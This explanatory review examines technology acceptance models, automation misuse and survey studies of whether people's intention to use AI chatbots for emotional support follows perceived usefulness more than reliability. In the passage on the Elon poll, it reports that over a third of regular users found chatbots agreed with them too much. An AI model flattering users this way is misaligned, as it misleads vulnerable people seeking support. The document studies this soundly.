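# Perceived usefulness, reliability and overreliance on AI mental-health tools

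## Acceptance models, automation misuse and chatbots used for emotional support

Perceived usefulness is a person's belief that a tool will help them achieve what they want, and perceived reliability is their belief that its output is consistently correct or sound. Surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) tools for mental health often find that people's intention to use a tool depends more on its perceived usefulness than on its perceived reliability. This pattern may indicate overreliance, in which people act on a tool's output when they would do better not to, depending on how their questionnaire answers relate to what they later do with specific advice.

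Two research traditions that developed mostly separately are relevant to how people use chatbots for emotional support. Information-systems researchers, many of them in business schools, have studied since the 1980s why people adopt or reject computer systems. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines in cockpits and control rooms, examine whether people rely on automated aids at the right moments.

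### The Technology Acceptance Model

The most common survey of technology acceptance derives from a doctoral thesis in management at MIT, *A Technology Acceptance Model for Empirically Testing New End-User Information Systems* (Davis, 1985). In the early 1980s, companies were spending heavily on office software that employees could choose not to use. Davis proposed showing people a prototype briefly, measuring how motivated they were to use it, and predicting from that whether they would. He adapted a theory of motivation from the psychologist Martin Fishbein.

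In Fishbein's theory, a person's intention to do something is the immediate cause of doing it. The intention (BI) is a weighted sum of the person's attitude to the act (A) and the perceived wishes of people who matter to them (SN, for "subjective norm"):

BI = w₁A + w₂SN

Attitude in turn adds up the consequences the person expects. Each belief about a consequence (b, a subjective probability) counts in proportion to how good or bad the person thinks that consequence would be (e):

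A = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + … + bₙeₙ

The Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) replaces this open-ended list of beliefs with two that apply to any computer system. In the original office setting, perceived usefulness was the belief that a system would improve one's job performance, and perceived ease of use was the belief that using it would take little effort. A system's features affect use through these beliefs. In the version that became standard, both beliefs shape attitude, attitude shapes intention, and intention leads to use. Perceived ease of use also increases perceived usefulness, since a program that takes less effort leaves more time for the job. Perceived usefulness also affects intention directly, so an employee who dislikes a program may still plan to use it because it gets the work done.

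The questionnaire is short. For the usefulness items, respondents rate how likely a named program is to help them finish tasks more quickly, raise their productivity or make their job easier. The ease items cover whether it would be easy to learn to operate the program and to become skilful with it. An item adapted for a mental-health chatbot might read, "Using this chatbot would help me cope with stress."

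Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, tested scales for usefulness and ease of use on 152 users and four programs. Usefulness correlated 0.63 with how much people reported already using a program and, in a second study, 0.85 with how much they predicted they would use one. Ease of use correlated 0.45 and 0.59 with the same measures. The 0.85 correlation is high, but it compares people's opinions of a program with their own predictions, not with their later use of it.

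In *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989), Davis, Richard Bagozzi and Paul Warshaw followed 107 users of one system for 14 weeks. By the end, perceived usefulness explained more than half of the variance in intentions to use the system. Ease of use had a small effect that faded, and subjective norms had none. Users' intentions after an hour's introduction correlated 0.35 with their use 14 weeks later, explaining about 12% of the variance in use. At the end of the period, the correlation between intention and use was 0.63.

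In 2003 Viswanath Venkatesh, Michael Morris, Gordon Davis and Fred Davis merged TAM with seven rival models into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). Usefulness became "performance expectancy" and ease of use became "effort expectancy". UTAUT added social influence as a third cause of the intention to use a technology, and "facilitating conditions", the equipment and help available to a person, as a direct cause of use. Age, gender, experience and whether use is voluntary alter the strength of these links. Many surveys of AI tools for mental health use TAM or UTAUT with extra questions about trust, privacy or stigma.

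Those extra questions are necessary because neither model includes reliability as a separate factor. In TAM, the belief that a tool is often wrong can lower a person's intention to use it only by making the tool seem less useful or harder to use. The model allows for a person to think a tool is both error-prone and useful, as many people think of weather forecasts.

TAM also has no variable for whether use benefits the user. The thesis acknowledged this omission, "leaving the use-performance issue aside for the moment", and the study of 107 users presented its results as a help with underused technology. That priority made sense when the likely failure was an expensive system that nobody used. But a high acceptance score shows only that people are willing to use a system and doesn't measure whether it helps them. Explaining how that willingness can lead to harm requires research on automation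 misuse.

### Use, misuse and disuse of automation

*Humans and Automation* (1997), by Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist at the Catholic University of America, and Victor Riley, of the Honeywell Technology Center, supplied the standard vocabulary. It defines *use* as a human operator voluntarily turning automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which can show up as a failure to monitor it or as a biased decision. *Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation. *Abuse* is the automation of a function by designers and managers without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it, and it can lead to both misuse and disuse.

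John Lee and Neville Moray had volunteers run a laboratory simulation of an orange juice pasteurization plant for two hours a day over three days. The volunteers could set each of three subsystems to manual or automatic control and change the setting at any time. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) report in *A Framework of Automation Use*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, that the volunteers seldom made changes. Even after a subsystem failed, most kept the allocation they had chosen for that session.

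The same report opens its discussion of misuse with an air crash. In December 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757, descending through a valley towards Cali in Colombia, typed part of the code for a navigation beacon into the flight computer. The computer returned a list of matches, headed by a beacon at Bogotá, many miles behind the aircraft. The crew picked the first entry, as they had learned to do. The aircraft began a turn towards Bogotá and hit a mountain.

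Disuse commonly starts with false alarms. Suppose a fault occurs in one of every thousand checks, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. It will sound about eleven times in a thousand checks, and about ten of those alarms will be false. Operators learn to ignore the alarm, even when the fault is real. Parasuraman and Riley traced the problem to designers who set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is.

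"Overreliance" and "underutilization" imply that there is a right amount of reliance, which later work defined more exactly. Dzindolet and colleagues start from a rational decision maker, who relies on an aid when doing so brings larger gains or smaller losses than the alternative. Disuse is failing to rely on the aid in that situation, and misuse is relying on it when ignoring it would bring a better outcome. Because the standard is comparative, someone may be right to rely on an aid that errs often if they err more often themselves, and an expert can misuse a very accurate aid. In one of the experiments they cite, students learned that an aid had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials, and 67% still chose to ignore its decisions. This counts as disuse because the definition depends on outcomes, however good the students' reasons seemed to them.

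Misuse defined this way can also be measured. In another experiment, participants saw about 200 photographs of terrain for three-quarters of a second each. Roughly half contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated detector announced "present" or "absent", and the participant then decided whether a soldier was there. The researchers measured misuse as the participant's error rate on pictures the detector got wrong, and disuse as the error rate on pictures it got right. Misuse was 27% and disuse 13%, and misuse was higher whether the detector was accurate 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. The measure is a little crude, since a participant who would have missed the soldier unaided counts as having misused the detector. Still, it is based on what people decided and whether they were correct, while an acceptance survey collects only their opinions.

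Always following an aid that is right nine times in ten is a good policy for someone whose own judgment is right six times in ten. They will still act on a wrong answer about one time in ten, and judged on that case alone, they have over-relied. A single bad outcome is therefore weak evidence that a person relies too much on a tool. Judging that requires knowing how often they follow the tool when it is right and when it is wrong, and what they would have done without it. The outcome definition also leaves open why a person chose badly. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), by Hall Beck, Mary Dzindolet and Linda Pierce, distinguishes people who misjudge which option performs better from people who know and choose the other.

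### Which tools, and how many people use them

People who seek emotional support from AI mostly choose between two kinds of tool. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions on almost anything, and their makers did not build them for counselling. Purpose-built apps mainly offer support with mood or anxiety. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, 2026) gives Woebot and Replika as examples. However, Replika is closer to an artificial companion than to a course of therapy, and Woebot's maker closed the app in 2025. The type of tool matters for reliability because a developer can check a narrow set of scripted exercises far more thoroughly than open conversation.

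In November, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. These figures exclude the many adults who don't use AI. The firmest figure for all US adults comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 respondents in February 2026. It found that one adult in ten uses chatbots for emotional support, which would be more than 25 million people. About half of adults use chatbots at all, so this is roughly a fifth of chatbot users. Among all adults under 30, including those who don't use chatbots, the share is one in five, according to *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional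 support* (Pew Research Center, 2026), a chart from the same survey. A national study covered in HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) found a similar share among adolescents, 19.2% of whom use chatbots when they feel sad, nervous or stressed.

Other surveys give much higher numbers, mainly because their questions are broader. A May 2026 poll by Elon University and The Washington Post, which Newsday carried, found that 27% of Americans bring chatbots personal, emotional or social queries, a category that includes relationship advice and entertainment. A George Mason University survey of 507 adults in December 2025 found that 53.6% used AI to help manage "stress, anxiety, or other mental health needs", according to Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*. Someone who asks a chatbot for a breathing exercise before an exam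 might well answer yes to the George Mason question but no to Pew's.

Ueda surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 from a commercial panel that does not represent the population, and found that 35% used AI for mental-health concerns in a typical week. Only 5.5% were heavy users (daily use or long sessions several days a week). Respondents who had thought about suicide in the past year had about 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users, after adjustment for other characteristics. The people whom bad advice could harm most therefore seem to be over-represented among heavy users.

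These figures show how many people open a chatbot in a certain frame of mind. They don't measure reliance, because a person can do that every evening without acting on any of the chatbot's replies.

### From usefulness to overreliance in four steps

The worry about acceptance surveys compresses an argument that has four parts:

1. Intention to use an AI tool for mental health depends on perceived usefulness more than on perceived reliability.
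2. Intention becomes use, and use becomes reliance on what the tool advises.
3. People who rely on a tool for reasons other than its accuracy will follow it when it is wrong.
4. In emotional support, following a wrong answer is what overreliance consists of.

If all four hold, a survey in which perceived usefulness outweighs perceived reliability is an early sign of misuse. If any one fails, the survey no longer predicts misuse, though people might still over-rely on chatbots for reasons the questionnaire did not cover.

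Acceptance research directly addresses the first step and partly addresses the first half of the second. The 14-week study linked people's intentions to their actual use of a system. It did not measure whether they acted on the system's advice, a question that would hardly have applied to most office software in 1989, since programs such as word processors gave no advice.

The third step holds only if people who find a tool useful follow most of its suggestions and are poor at spotting bad advice. A low weight on reliability in a survey establishes neither. Suppose a chatbot gives 90 good pieces of advice and 10 bad ones, and a user pays no attention to which is which. If she follows 80% of the advice, she will act on 8 bad pieces and pass up 18 good ones. If she follows 20%, she will act on 2 bad pieces and pass up 72 good ones, so her problem is overwhelmingly disuse. In the Elon poll,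 nearly 60% of regular personal and emotional users called chatbots very or moderately helpful with personal decisions, while over a third said that chatbots agreed with them too much. The two groups may not overlap, but at least some regular users have noticed a fault that should make them discount the advice.

The fourth step borrows a scoring system from experiments in which a photograph either contains a soldier or doesn't, and the experimenter knows which. When someone tells a chatbot late at night that they feel worthless, there is no single correct reply to score against. Some replies would plainly be wrong, such as encouragement to self-harm or false information about a drug. For many others, whether the person would have done better to ignore the reply depends on what else they could have done that night and what they do the next day.

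## Does intention follow usefulness rather than reliability?

The clearest support for the first step of the argument comes from an Australian study, *What factors predict user acceptance of ChatGPT for mental and physical healthcare* (Kelly, Kaye and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 216 adults who had used ChatGPT at least once. Participants rated how useful, easy to use and trustworthy it would be for mental-health advice, how much they worried about privacy, and whether they intended to use it that way. They answered the same questions about physical health, with the order of the two topics randomised. Usefulness was the best predictor of intention for mental health, but trust predicted intention slightly better than usefulness did for physical health.

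Most participants were young, with an average age of 26.5, and three-quarters were women. Many were psychology undergraduates taking part for course credit. Only about one in ten had used ChatGPT for health information in the previous two weeks, so most were judging a use they had not recently tried. They read a short scenario, such as feeling down or having a knee injury, and answered on scales from 1 to 7. The mean intention to use ChatGPT for mental health was 3.77, a little below the neutral midpoint of 4.

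The researchers then ran a regression for each topic. The standardised coefficient, β, is the change in intention, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in one predictor while the others stay fixed.

| Predictor of intention | Mental health (β) | Physical health (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | .419 | .293 |
| Trust | .244 | .317 |
| Privacy concerns | −.128 | −.058 (not significant) |
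| Perceived ease of use | .064 (not significant) | .148 |

Age and gender made no difference. The full model accounted for 44% of the variance in intention for mental health and 43% for physical health.

In the mental-health column, usefulness has well over one and a half times the weight of trust, which is the pattern that worries people. But a sample of 216 people is too small to establish that usefulness outweighs trust at all. In raw scale points, the coefficients are 0.50 for usefulness (95% CI 0.31 to 0.69) and 0.32 for trust (95% CI 0.14 to 0.50), so the intervals overlap. Allowing for the correlation between the two estimates, the gap is about 1.1 standard errors. If the true weights were equal, a gap at least that large would occur in roughly one sample in four.

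The physical-health results also cast some doubt on the worry. The same people rated the same chatbot, and the ranking reversed. If a low weight on trust is a sign of carelessness, these people were careless about their mental health but not their physical health. That is possible, but sampling error is a simpler explanation.

### How far the two scales overlap

Kelly and colleagues did not measure perceived reliability separately. On their six-item trust scale, respondents rated whether ChatGPT would be dependable, reliable, honest and trustworthy, whether it would care about them, and whether it would provide "a favorable service". Only two of these items are about reliability. The item about caring has more to do with companionship, and a favourable service is hard to tell apart from a useful one. A respondent who doubts ChatGPT's reliability can therefore get the same trust score as one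 who doesn't, by rating it higher on caring.

The usefulness scale has a similar problem in reverse. Its four items cover whether ChatGPT would be useful, improve the person's productivity, enhance their effectiveness and let them seek advice quickly. The item on speed has nothing to do with accuracy, but someone who thinks the advice is usually wrong would find it hard to believe that it would make them more effective.

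As one would expect, the scores move together. In the mental-health scenario, intention correlated .626 with usefulness and .574 with trust, and usefulness correlated .664 with trust. These three numbers are enough to work out how much of the variance in intention belongs to each predictor. For two predictors with correlations r₁ and r₂ with the outcome, and r₁₂ with each other, the share of variance they explain together is

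R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Together, usefulness and trust explain (.392 + .329 − .477) / (1 − .441), or about .437, of the variance in intention. Trust alone explains .329 (its correlation squared), so usefulness adds .107. Usefulness alone explains .392, so trust adds .045. Either predictor could account for the remaining .285. The same calculation for physical health gives different unique shares and a similarly large shared part.

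| Share of variance in intention | Mental health | Physical health |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to usefulness | .107 | .090 |
| Unique to trust | .045 | .081 |
| Shared by both | .285 | .252 |
| Total for the two predictors | .437 | .423 |

Perceived usefulness and trust therefore share about two-thirds of the variance they explain in mental-health intentions. The claim that usefulness matters more than trust rests on comparing the 11% of total variance that usefulness alone explains with the 4% that trust alone explains. Another 28% could be attributed to either.

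The order in which researchers enter predictors can make trust look less important than it is. Kelly and colleagues entered usefulness and ease of use first, which raised the explained variance by 40 percentage points, and then trust and privacy concerns, which raised it by another 6. If they had entered trust first and alone, it would have explained 33% of the variance, and usefulness would have added 11 points. The coefficient for usefulness also fell from .578 to .419 when trust and privacy concerns entered the model, because part of its apparent effect was shared with them.

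### Why a larger coefficient does not mean that people ignore reliability

Suppose a man who asks a chatbot for sleep advice discovers that half of its tips are wrong, decides that it is useless, and no longer intends to ask it. Its unreliability changed his intention by making it seem less useful. A regression that includes beliefs about both usefulness and reliability compares people who find the chatbot equally useful, so it attributes his change of mind entirely to usefulness.

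The Australian figures show how large this effect could be. In a model with only trust and usefulness as predictors, trust has a direct weight of about .28. If trust also makes people see a tool as more useful, it has a further effect of .29 through usefulness (.664 × .438, where .438 is the weight of usefulness in the same model). The two effects add up to the full correlation of .57, so on this reading about half of the influence of trust on intention is included in the coefficient for usefulness.

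In *A Study on the Factors Associated with College Students' Intention to Use*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) surveyed 375 volunteers about AI-based mental health services. They defined trust as the belief that a system is credible, reliable and dependable. Usefulness, trust and accessibility were each associated with intention to use the services. They also found a significant chain of associations in which trust came before usefulness. Students who saw the AI as more human-like also saw it as more empathic, trusted it more, found it more useful and were readier to use it.

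A survey taken at one moment cannot show that perceived reliability increases people's intention to use a tool by making it seem more useful. Someone who feels better after talking to a chatbot may conclude that it is dependable. General enthusiasm for new technology could also raise every score on the questionnaire, in which case neither belief would have much effect on intention. All three explanations predict the same correlations, but perceived reliability drives intention only in the first.

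Coefficients also depend on how much respondents differ. If everyone in a sample thought a chatbot equally reliable, perceived reliability would predict nothing, even if they would all abandon the chatbot after a serious mistake. The Australian survey included only people who had already used ChatGPT, and two of the surveys discussed below excluded from their analysis anyone who had never used a chatbot for psychotherapy or emotional support. People who avoided chatbots entirely because they seemed unreliable are therefore likely to be missing, which would reduce the variation in perceived reliability and make its coefficient smaller.

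After these corrections, the result supports only a narrower claim, that among people who trust ChatGPT equally, those who find it more useful are more willing to use it. The worry about overreliance depends on there being people who doubt the tool's reliability but intend to use it anyway. Such people may well exist. If scores for trust and intention follow a bell curve, a correlation of .574 implies that about three in ten people with below-average trust have above-average intention. But average intention in this sample was close to neutral, so above-average intention may not mean a firm plan to use ChatGPT, and low trust may reflect doubts about its honesty or warmth rather than its reliability. To find people who knowingly accept unreliability, a researcher would have to count respondents who rate the tool's reliability low but firmly plan to use it, and a regression coefficient does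 not provide that count.

### Two surveys of people with other backgrounds

A Chinese survey used a trust scale closer to reliability and still found that intention followed usefulness more closely than trust. In *The Influence of Task and Group Disparities over Users' Attitudes*, He, Wang and He analysed answers from 222 people in mainland China who had used large language models for psychotherapy. Their trust score was the sum of ratings for reliability, accuracy, traceability, trust and dependability, three of which concern whether the output is sound. They took the scale from a study of range displays in electric cars.

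Each extra point of usefulness was associated with 0.54 more points of intention, and each extra point of trust with 0.27. These figures are not directly comparable because the scales have different lengths. Adjusting for the spread of scores gives standardised weights of roughly .49 for usefulness and .28 for trust, close to the Australian survey's .42 and .24. This is better evidence for the first step than the Australian survey, because less of the trust score measures warmth or service. The objection about the man who wanted to sleep still applies, since someone who thinks a tool is inaccurate has a reason to think it useless.

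The link between trust and intention also varied with anxiety. He and colleagues gave participants a standard screening questionnaire and found that intention rose most steeply with trust among those whose anxiety was in the normal range. Highly anxious people tended to accept the tools more readily, and their intentions depended less on trust. This would matter if it held up, because bad advice is a real risk for anxious people. But only 34 of the 222 participants had normal anxiety scores, so the comparison group is small.

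A result from Malaysia seems to contradict the idea that intention follows usefulness. *Factors influencing perceived benefits and behavioral intention to use mental health chatbots* (Naji, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 351 professional employees, including engineers, teachers and accountants. Perceived benefits did not predict intention to use a mental-health chatbot (β = 0.107, p = .464). The researchers suggested that trust, privacy and credibility might matter more.

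This is weak evidence against usefulness, because the study split usefulness between two variables. Performance expectancy, the name for usefulness in UTAUT, was combined with effort expectancy, social influence and facilitating conditions in a single composite. The composite's 20 items were poorly related, and on average it explained only 32% of their variance, below the usual minimum of 50%. "Perceived benefits" was a separate scale, which Naji and colleagues defined as covering usefulness, enjoyment and trust. A null result for such a mixture cannot show which component was responsible. Their suggestion about trust and credibility is a conjecture, since they measured neither on a separate scale. The article also gives the share of respondents aged 25 to 34 as 38% in its text and 30% in its table, which reduces confidence in its finer statistics.

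### Reliability as a predictor of its own

Of these six surveys on AI for mental health, only one tested concern about reliability as a separate predictor, and there it clearly predicted lower intention to use AI. *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* (Park, Brown and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,155 students at a university in the south-eastern United States and 651 American adults recruited online to approximate the national mix of age, gender and ethnicity. Participants rated generative AI and human therapists from 0 to 100 on the same seven benefits, such as emotional support, coping skills and affordability, and five barriers, such as privacy, stigma and doubts about reliability.

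The researchers had 24 overlapping beliefs to compare as predictors, so they used the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. They repeated it on many random subsamples and kept the predictors it selected in at least 80% of them. It selected doubt about the reliability of AI in every subsample of both groups.

Among students, a one-standard-deviation increase in doubt about reliability was associated with a 5.3-point drop in the intention to use AI regularly for mental health. The strongest benefit, help with relationships, was associated with a 5.4-point rise, and emotional support with a 5.0-point rise. Students' doubts about reliability were therefore about as strongly related to intention as any single benefit. Among the adults, emotional support had by far the strongest association, a rise of 11.2 points, compared with a drop of 4.3 for doubt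 about reliability. The lasso distorts coefficients somewhat, particularly when it selects among similar beliefs, so small differences between these figures mean little, but the gap among adults is too wide to dismiss for that reason.

The adult result fits the first step if "usefulness" means feeling supported. The beliefs closest to usefulness in the workplace sense, that AI can teach coping skills, give clear information and be available at any hour, did not robustly predict intention in either group. But the adult result does not fit the idea that people disregard reliability, because adults' doubts about AI predicted lower intentions even after the model adjusted for how supportive and personal they thought AI could be.

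Even this measure mixes reliability with usefulness, because its items covered doubts about the "reliability or helpfulness" of the support. Some of the 5.3 points may come from people who thought the answers would be accurate but unhelpful.

Students who doubted the reliability of human therapists were more willing to use AI (3.1 points per standard deviation), and adults who doubted the reliability of AI were somewhat more willing to see a therapist. Comparing the two options is a sensible way to weigh reliability, and it matches the comparative standard in the human-factors definition of misuse. Someone who rates a chatbot as mediocre and the available therapists as worse has a reason to use the chatbot. A questionnaire about the chatbot alone would make that person seem indifferent to reliability.

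Both groups in Park and colleagues' study still had plenty of doubts about AI's reliability. On average, students rated their concern about it at 69 out of 100, compared with 49 for therapists, and adults rated theirs at 63, compared with 57. The average intention to use AI regularly was 26 among students and 37 among adults, compared with 56 and 59 for a therapist.

### Older, poorer and less educated users

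The strongest claim that some people disregard trust comes from the largest survey. In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 1,343 people in seven Western countries who already used chatbots for emotional support. They measured self-reported use rather than intention. Respondents rated how far they used the chatbot frequently, as part of their routine, and as one of the first places they turned. In a structural equation model, which estimates several linked regressions at once, the standardised path to use was .476 from perceived benefits and .348 from trust.

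The order is the same here, but the gap is narrower. As in Australia, trust and perceived benefits overlap heavily, with a correlation of about .80 after removing measurement noise. The benefits scale covers whether the chatbot's advice is useful for the person's specific situation, so it includes a judgment of quality.

The trust scale measures something broader than reliability. Its four items cover trust in the information or support, the credibility of the information, the chatbot's honesty about its limits, and overall trust. Privacy was the strongest predictor of trust (path coefficient .486), followed by the feeling that the chatbot adapted to the respondent (.261) and the chatbot's seeming human (.153). A person with a low trust score might therefore be worried about who reads the transcripts rather than about reliability.

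Amat-Lefort and colleagues then estimated the model separately for different groups. The figures below are unstandardised, so they can be compared within each column but not with the .476 and .348 above.

| Group | Respondents | Benefits to use | Trust to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,343 | .766 | .428 |
| Aged 18–34 | 520 | .738 | .416 |
| Aged 35–44 | 370 | .351 | .708 |
| Aged 45 and over | 453 | 1.179 | .165 (not significant) |
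| No college degree | 377 | 1.219 | .077 (not significant) |
| Undergraduate degree | 446 | .531 | .556 |
| Postgraduate or professional degree | 516 | .698 | .511 |
| UK and US | 368 | .561 | .418 |
| Italy and Spain | 398 | .996 | .205 |
| France, Germany and the Netherlands | 577 | .580 | .594 |
| Low social standing | 190 | no significant contrast | .145 (not significant) |
| Middle social standing | 727 | no significant contrast | .364 |
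| High social standing | 426 | no significant contrast | .482 |

The researchers concluded that older users, those without degrees and those of low social standing "bypass" trust and go by practical benefits, such as having someone to talk to at any hour without being judged. They worried that the people with the fewest other sources of help were using chatbots without first trusting them. By the four-step argument, these people would be the most likely to over-rely.

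The evidence is weakest for poorer users. "Low social standing" means that respondents placed themselves on one of the bottom four rungs of a ten-rung ladder, and only 190 did. The overall test for differences by social standing was not significant (p = .080). The difference in the effect of trust was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the researchers call it exploratory. The path of .145 in this group was not significant either, but there could still be a moderate effect that the sample was too small to detect.

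Age and education produced firmer contrasts, but the overlap between the scales complicates them as well. When two predictors correlate at around .80, their effects are hard to separate in a regression, and overestimating one tends to mean underestimating the other. Among the age and education groups, people aged 45 and over and people without degrees have the two smallest paths from trust and the two largest paths from benefits. This pattern probably reflects both real differences between groups and an unstable division of a shared effect.

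Selection may matter too. The survey began with 4,641 valid responses, but the analysis excluded everyone who did not use chatbots for emotional support. Distrust may mostly keep older people from starting. If so, the older users who remain will be those who trust chatbots enough to use one, and small differences in trust among them will not do much to predict how often they use it. A flat line between trust and use means only that, at a given level of perceived benefits, older users who trust the chatbot more do not use it more. All of them might still trust it a great deal.

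Several of the other groups reverse the order that the first step predicts. Among people aged 35 to 44, the path coefficient for trust was twice that for benefits. It was also slightly larger among people with undergraduate degrees and among users in France, Germany and the Netherlands. The raw coefficients depend on the spread of each scale, but rescaling them with the full-sample results widens the gap in all three groups. The larger weight of usefulness is therefore an average across groups that differ considerably, and it does not hold for people aged 35 to 44 or for the largest regional group in the study.

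### Perceived reliability is not actual reliability

The evidence so far concerns how reliable people believe a tool is. Overreliance depends on whether they respond to how reliable it actually is, which a survey about a single system cannot show. All 216 Australians rated ChatGPT, so its true rate of bad mental-health advice was in effect the same for everyone and could not correlate with their answers.

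Suppose that 200 people rate a chatbot, and the company then releases a version that makes twice as many mistakes. If everyone notices, and each person's reliability rating and intention to use the chatbot both drop by one point, a second survey would produce the same correlations and coefficients as the first, because the differences between people would not change. The second survey would also match the first if nobody noticed. A weight of .244 for trust therefore doesn't show whether users notice a chatbot's errors.

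Differences between respondents are partly a matter of temperament. He and colleagues tried to predict how much their Chinese participants trusted language models. By far the strongest predictor was a general propensity to trust, which they measured with items from a paper on complacency about automation. How often people had used the tools for psychotherapy was a much weaker predictor. If ratings of reliability mostly reflect how trusting the rater is, the coefficient for trust mostly compares trusting people with wary ones and has little to do with whether either group would notice a bad answer.

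Surveys that cover several chatbots have the same problem. Respondents in the seven-country study could have been thinking of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or another chatbot, and the quality of advice may well differ between them. But nobody scored the advice, so the study cannot distinguish people who rightly trust a good chatbot from people who wrongly trust a poor one. It also cannot test the worry that older and poorer users lack "calibrated" trust, because calibration is a match between trust and actual reliability, and the study measured only trust.

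The Australian data come closest to varying the task itself, because each person rated ChatGPT for two kinds of advice. They trusted it a little less for mental health than for physical health (3.63 against 3.83), found it less useful (4.18 against 4.51) and were less inclined to use it (3.77 against 3.96). All three differences were statistically significant. Kelly and colleagues cite evaluations in which ChatGPT gave correct and consistent answers in 71% of cardiology cases, and others in which its mental-health recommendations were judged inappropriate and somewhat dangerous. The respondents' ratings differ in the same direction. But those evaluations used different tests, so they do not establish how much worse ChatGPT was at one task than at the other, or whether a drop of a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale was large enough to reflect the difference.

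To measure how sensitive people are to a tool's actual reliability, a researcher has to vary that reliability. This means giving different people, or the same people at different times, tools with different known error rates, and recording what they believe about each tool and which of its answers they follow. The experiment with camouflaged soldiers varied the detector's accuracy, which is the essential part of this design. None of the six surveys varied reliability, and adding more questions would not have fixed that.

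## Intending to use a tool and relying on its answers

Someone who tells a survey that they intend to use a chatbot for low mood may never open it, may use it only once, or may use it every night and ignore its suggestions. The claim that intention leads to reliance therefore has to link four separate things: intending to use a tool, using it, using it often, and acting on a particular answer. Five of the six mental-health surveys described above measured intention, and the sixth asked people how much they used chatbots, but none recorded whether anyone acted on an answer.

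### How often people do what they intend

*The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports an average correlation of .53 between people's intentions and their later behaviour across 422 studies. That is a strong link by the standards of psychology, and intention predicts behaviour better than attitudes or personality do. Intention still leaves 72% of the variance in behaviour unexplained.

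Most of the mismatch comes from people who intend to act and don't. Prestwich and colleagues (2015) describe a review of research on exercise, condom use and cancer screening, in which a median of 47% of people who intended to act failed to, while a median of 7% of those who didn't intend to act did so anyway. Suppose that 50 people in a group of 100 intend to do something. At those rates, 26 or 27 of them would do it, along with three or four of the others. The correlation between intention and behaviour would be about .50, so a correlation of the usual size is compatible with almost half of the people who intend to act not doing so.

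People may fail to act on an intention because they forget, miss the opportunity or have second thoughts. Anxiety can also prevent them from acting. In one study that Sheeran and Webb cite, people who worried about an upcoming psychotherapy appointment were more likely to miss it, even if they firmly intended to go.

People may carry out more of their intentions to use a chatbot than to exercise. They follow through more often when the behaviour is easy, and opening an app takes much less effort than going for a run. The group who act without intending to could also be larger than 7%, because people who form intentions when calm often don't account for how they will feel when upset. Someone may rate her intention at 2 out of 7 on a quiet afternoon and still message ChatGPT at two in the morning, which a survey that measures intention only once would miss.

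A correlation also does not show that intention causes behaviour. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) reviews 47 experimental tests in which researchers strengthened the intentions of randomly chosen people and compared their later behaviour with a control group's. A medium-to-large change in intention produced a change in behaviour of only 0.36 standard deviations. An advertisement that convinces people they should try a chatbot would probably increase use by less than survey correlations suggest.

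Research on software has found similar problems. Wu and Du (2012), in *Toward a better understanding of behavioral intention and system usage constructs*, compared how strongly intention correlates with actual usage, the usage people report and people's own assessments of their usage. The correlation was weakest for actual usage, and they concluded that intention is "not a good surrogate for usage". Jeyaraj (2021), in *Rethinking the Intention to Behavior Link in Information Technology Use*, analysed 113 studies and found conflicting results on whether intention influences use at all. The studies' measures of use also mixed up past, current and future behaviour.

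These figures limit how well perceived usefulness can predict whether someone even opens a chatbot. In the Australian survey, usefulness correlated .626 with the intention to use ChatGPT for mental health. If usefulness affects use only through intention, and intention correlates .53 with use, then usefulness should correlate about .33 with use (.626 × .53) and explain about 11% of its variance. This calculation does not include the quality of the chatbot's answers.

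### A survey in which intention predicted engagement

One survey found a much closer link between intention and engagement. In *A New Research Model for Artificial Intelligence–Based Well-Being Chatbot Engagement*, Yang, Tavares and Oliveira (2024) surveyed 256 adults who had used a chatbot for mental health, recruited through Chinese social media. Most were young women with degrees. Their model explained 74% of the variance in engagement. Intention to engage had the largest weight (β = .464), followed by trust (.253) and habit (.154).

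However, respondents reported their own engagement by rating their agreement with statements about it on a seven-point scale, in the same questionnaire that asked about their intentions. The researchers did not count logins, minutes of use or completed modules, and they recommend that future studies collect real usage data.

The intention and engagement scales also overlapped heavily. Yang and colleagues measured this with the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, which estimates how strongly two scales would correlate without random measurement error. The ratio was .897, just under their limit of .90, and the average scores were 4.58 and 4.57. The coefficient of .464 therefore mostly shows that people who report intending to engage also report engaging. The link could easily be weaker in usage logs. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis of mental-health apps in which average retention after 15 days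 was only 3.9%, though most people who install such an app presumably intend to use it.

Trust predicted engagement but had no significant direct link to intention (β = .120, p = .11), so a survey that measured only intention would have made trust look unimportant. Feelings about the chatbot, social influence and compatibility with the person's needs and habits significantly predicted intention, but the beliefs closest to perceived usefulness, that the chatbot has good consequences and improves on the alternatives, did not. However, the difference between the coefficients for compatibility (.149) and improving on the alternatives (.120) is too small to mean much when the scales overlap this heavily.

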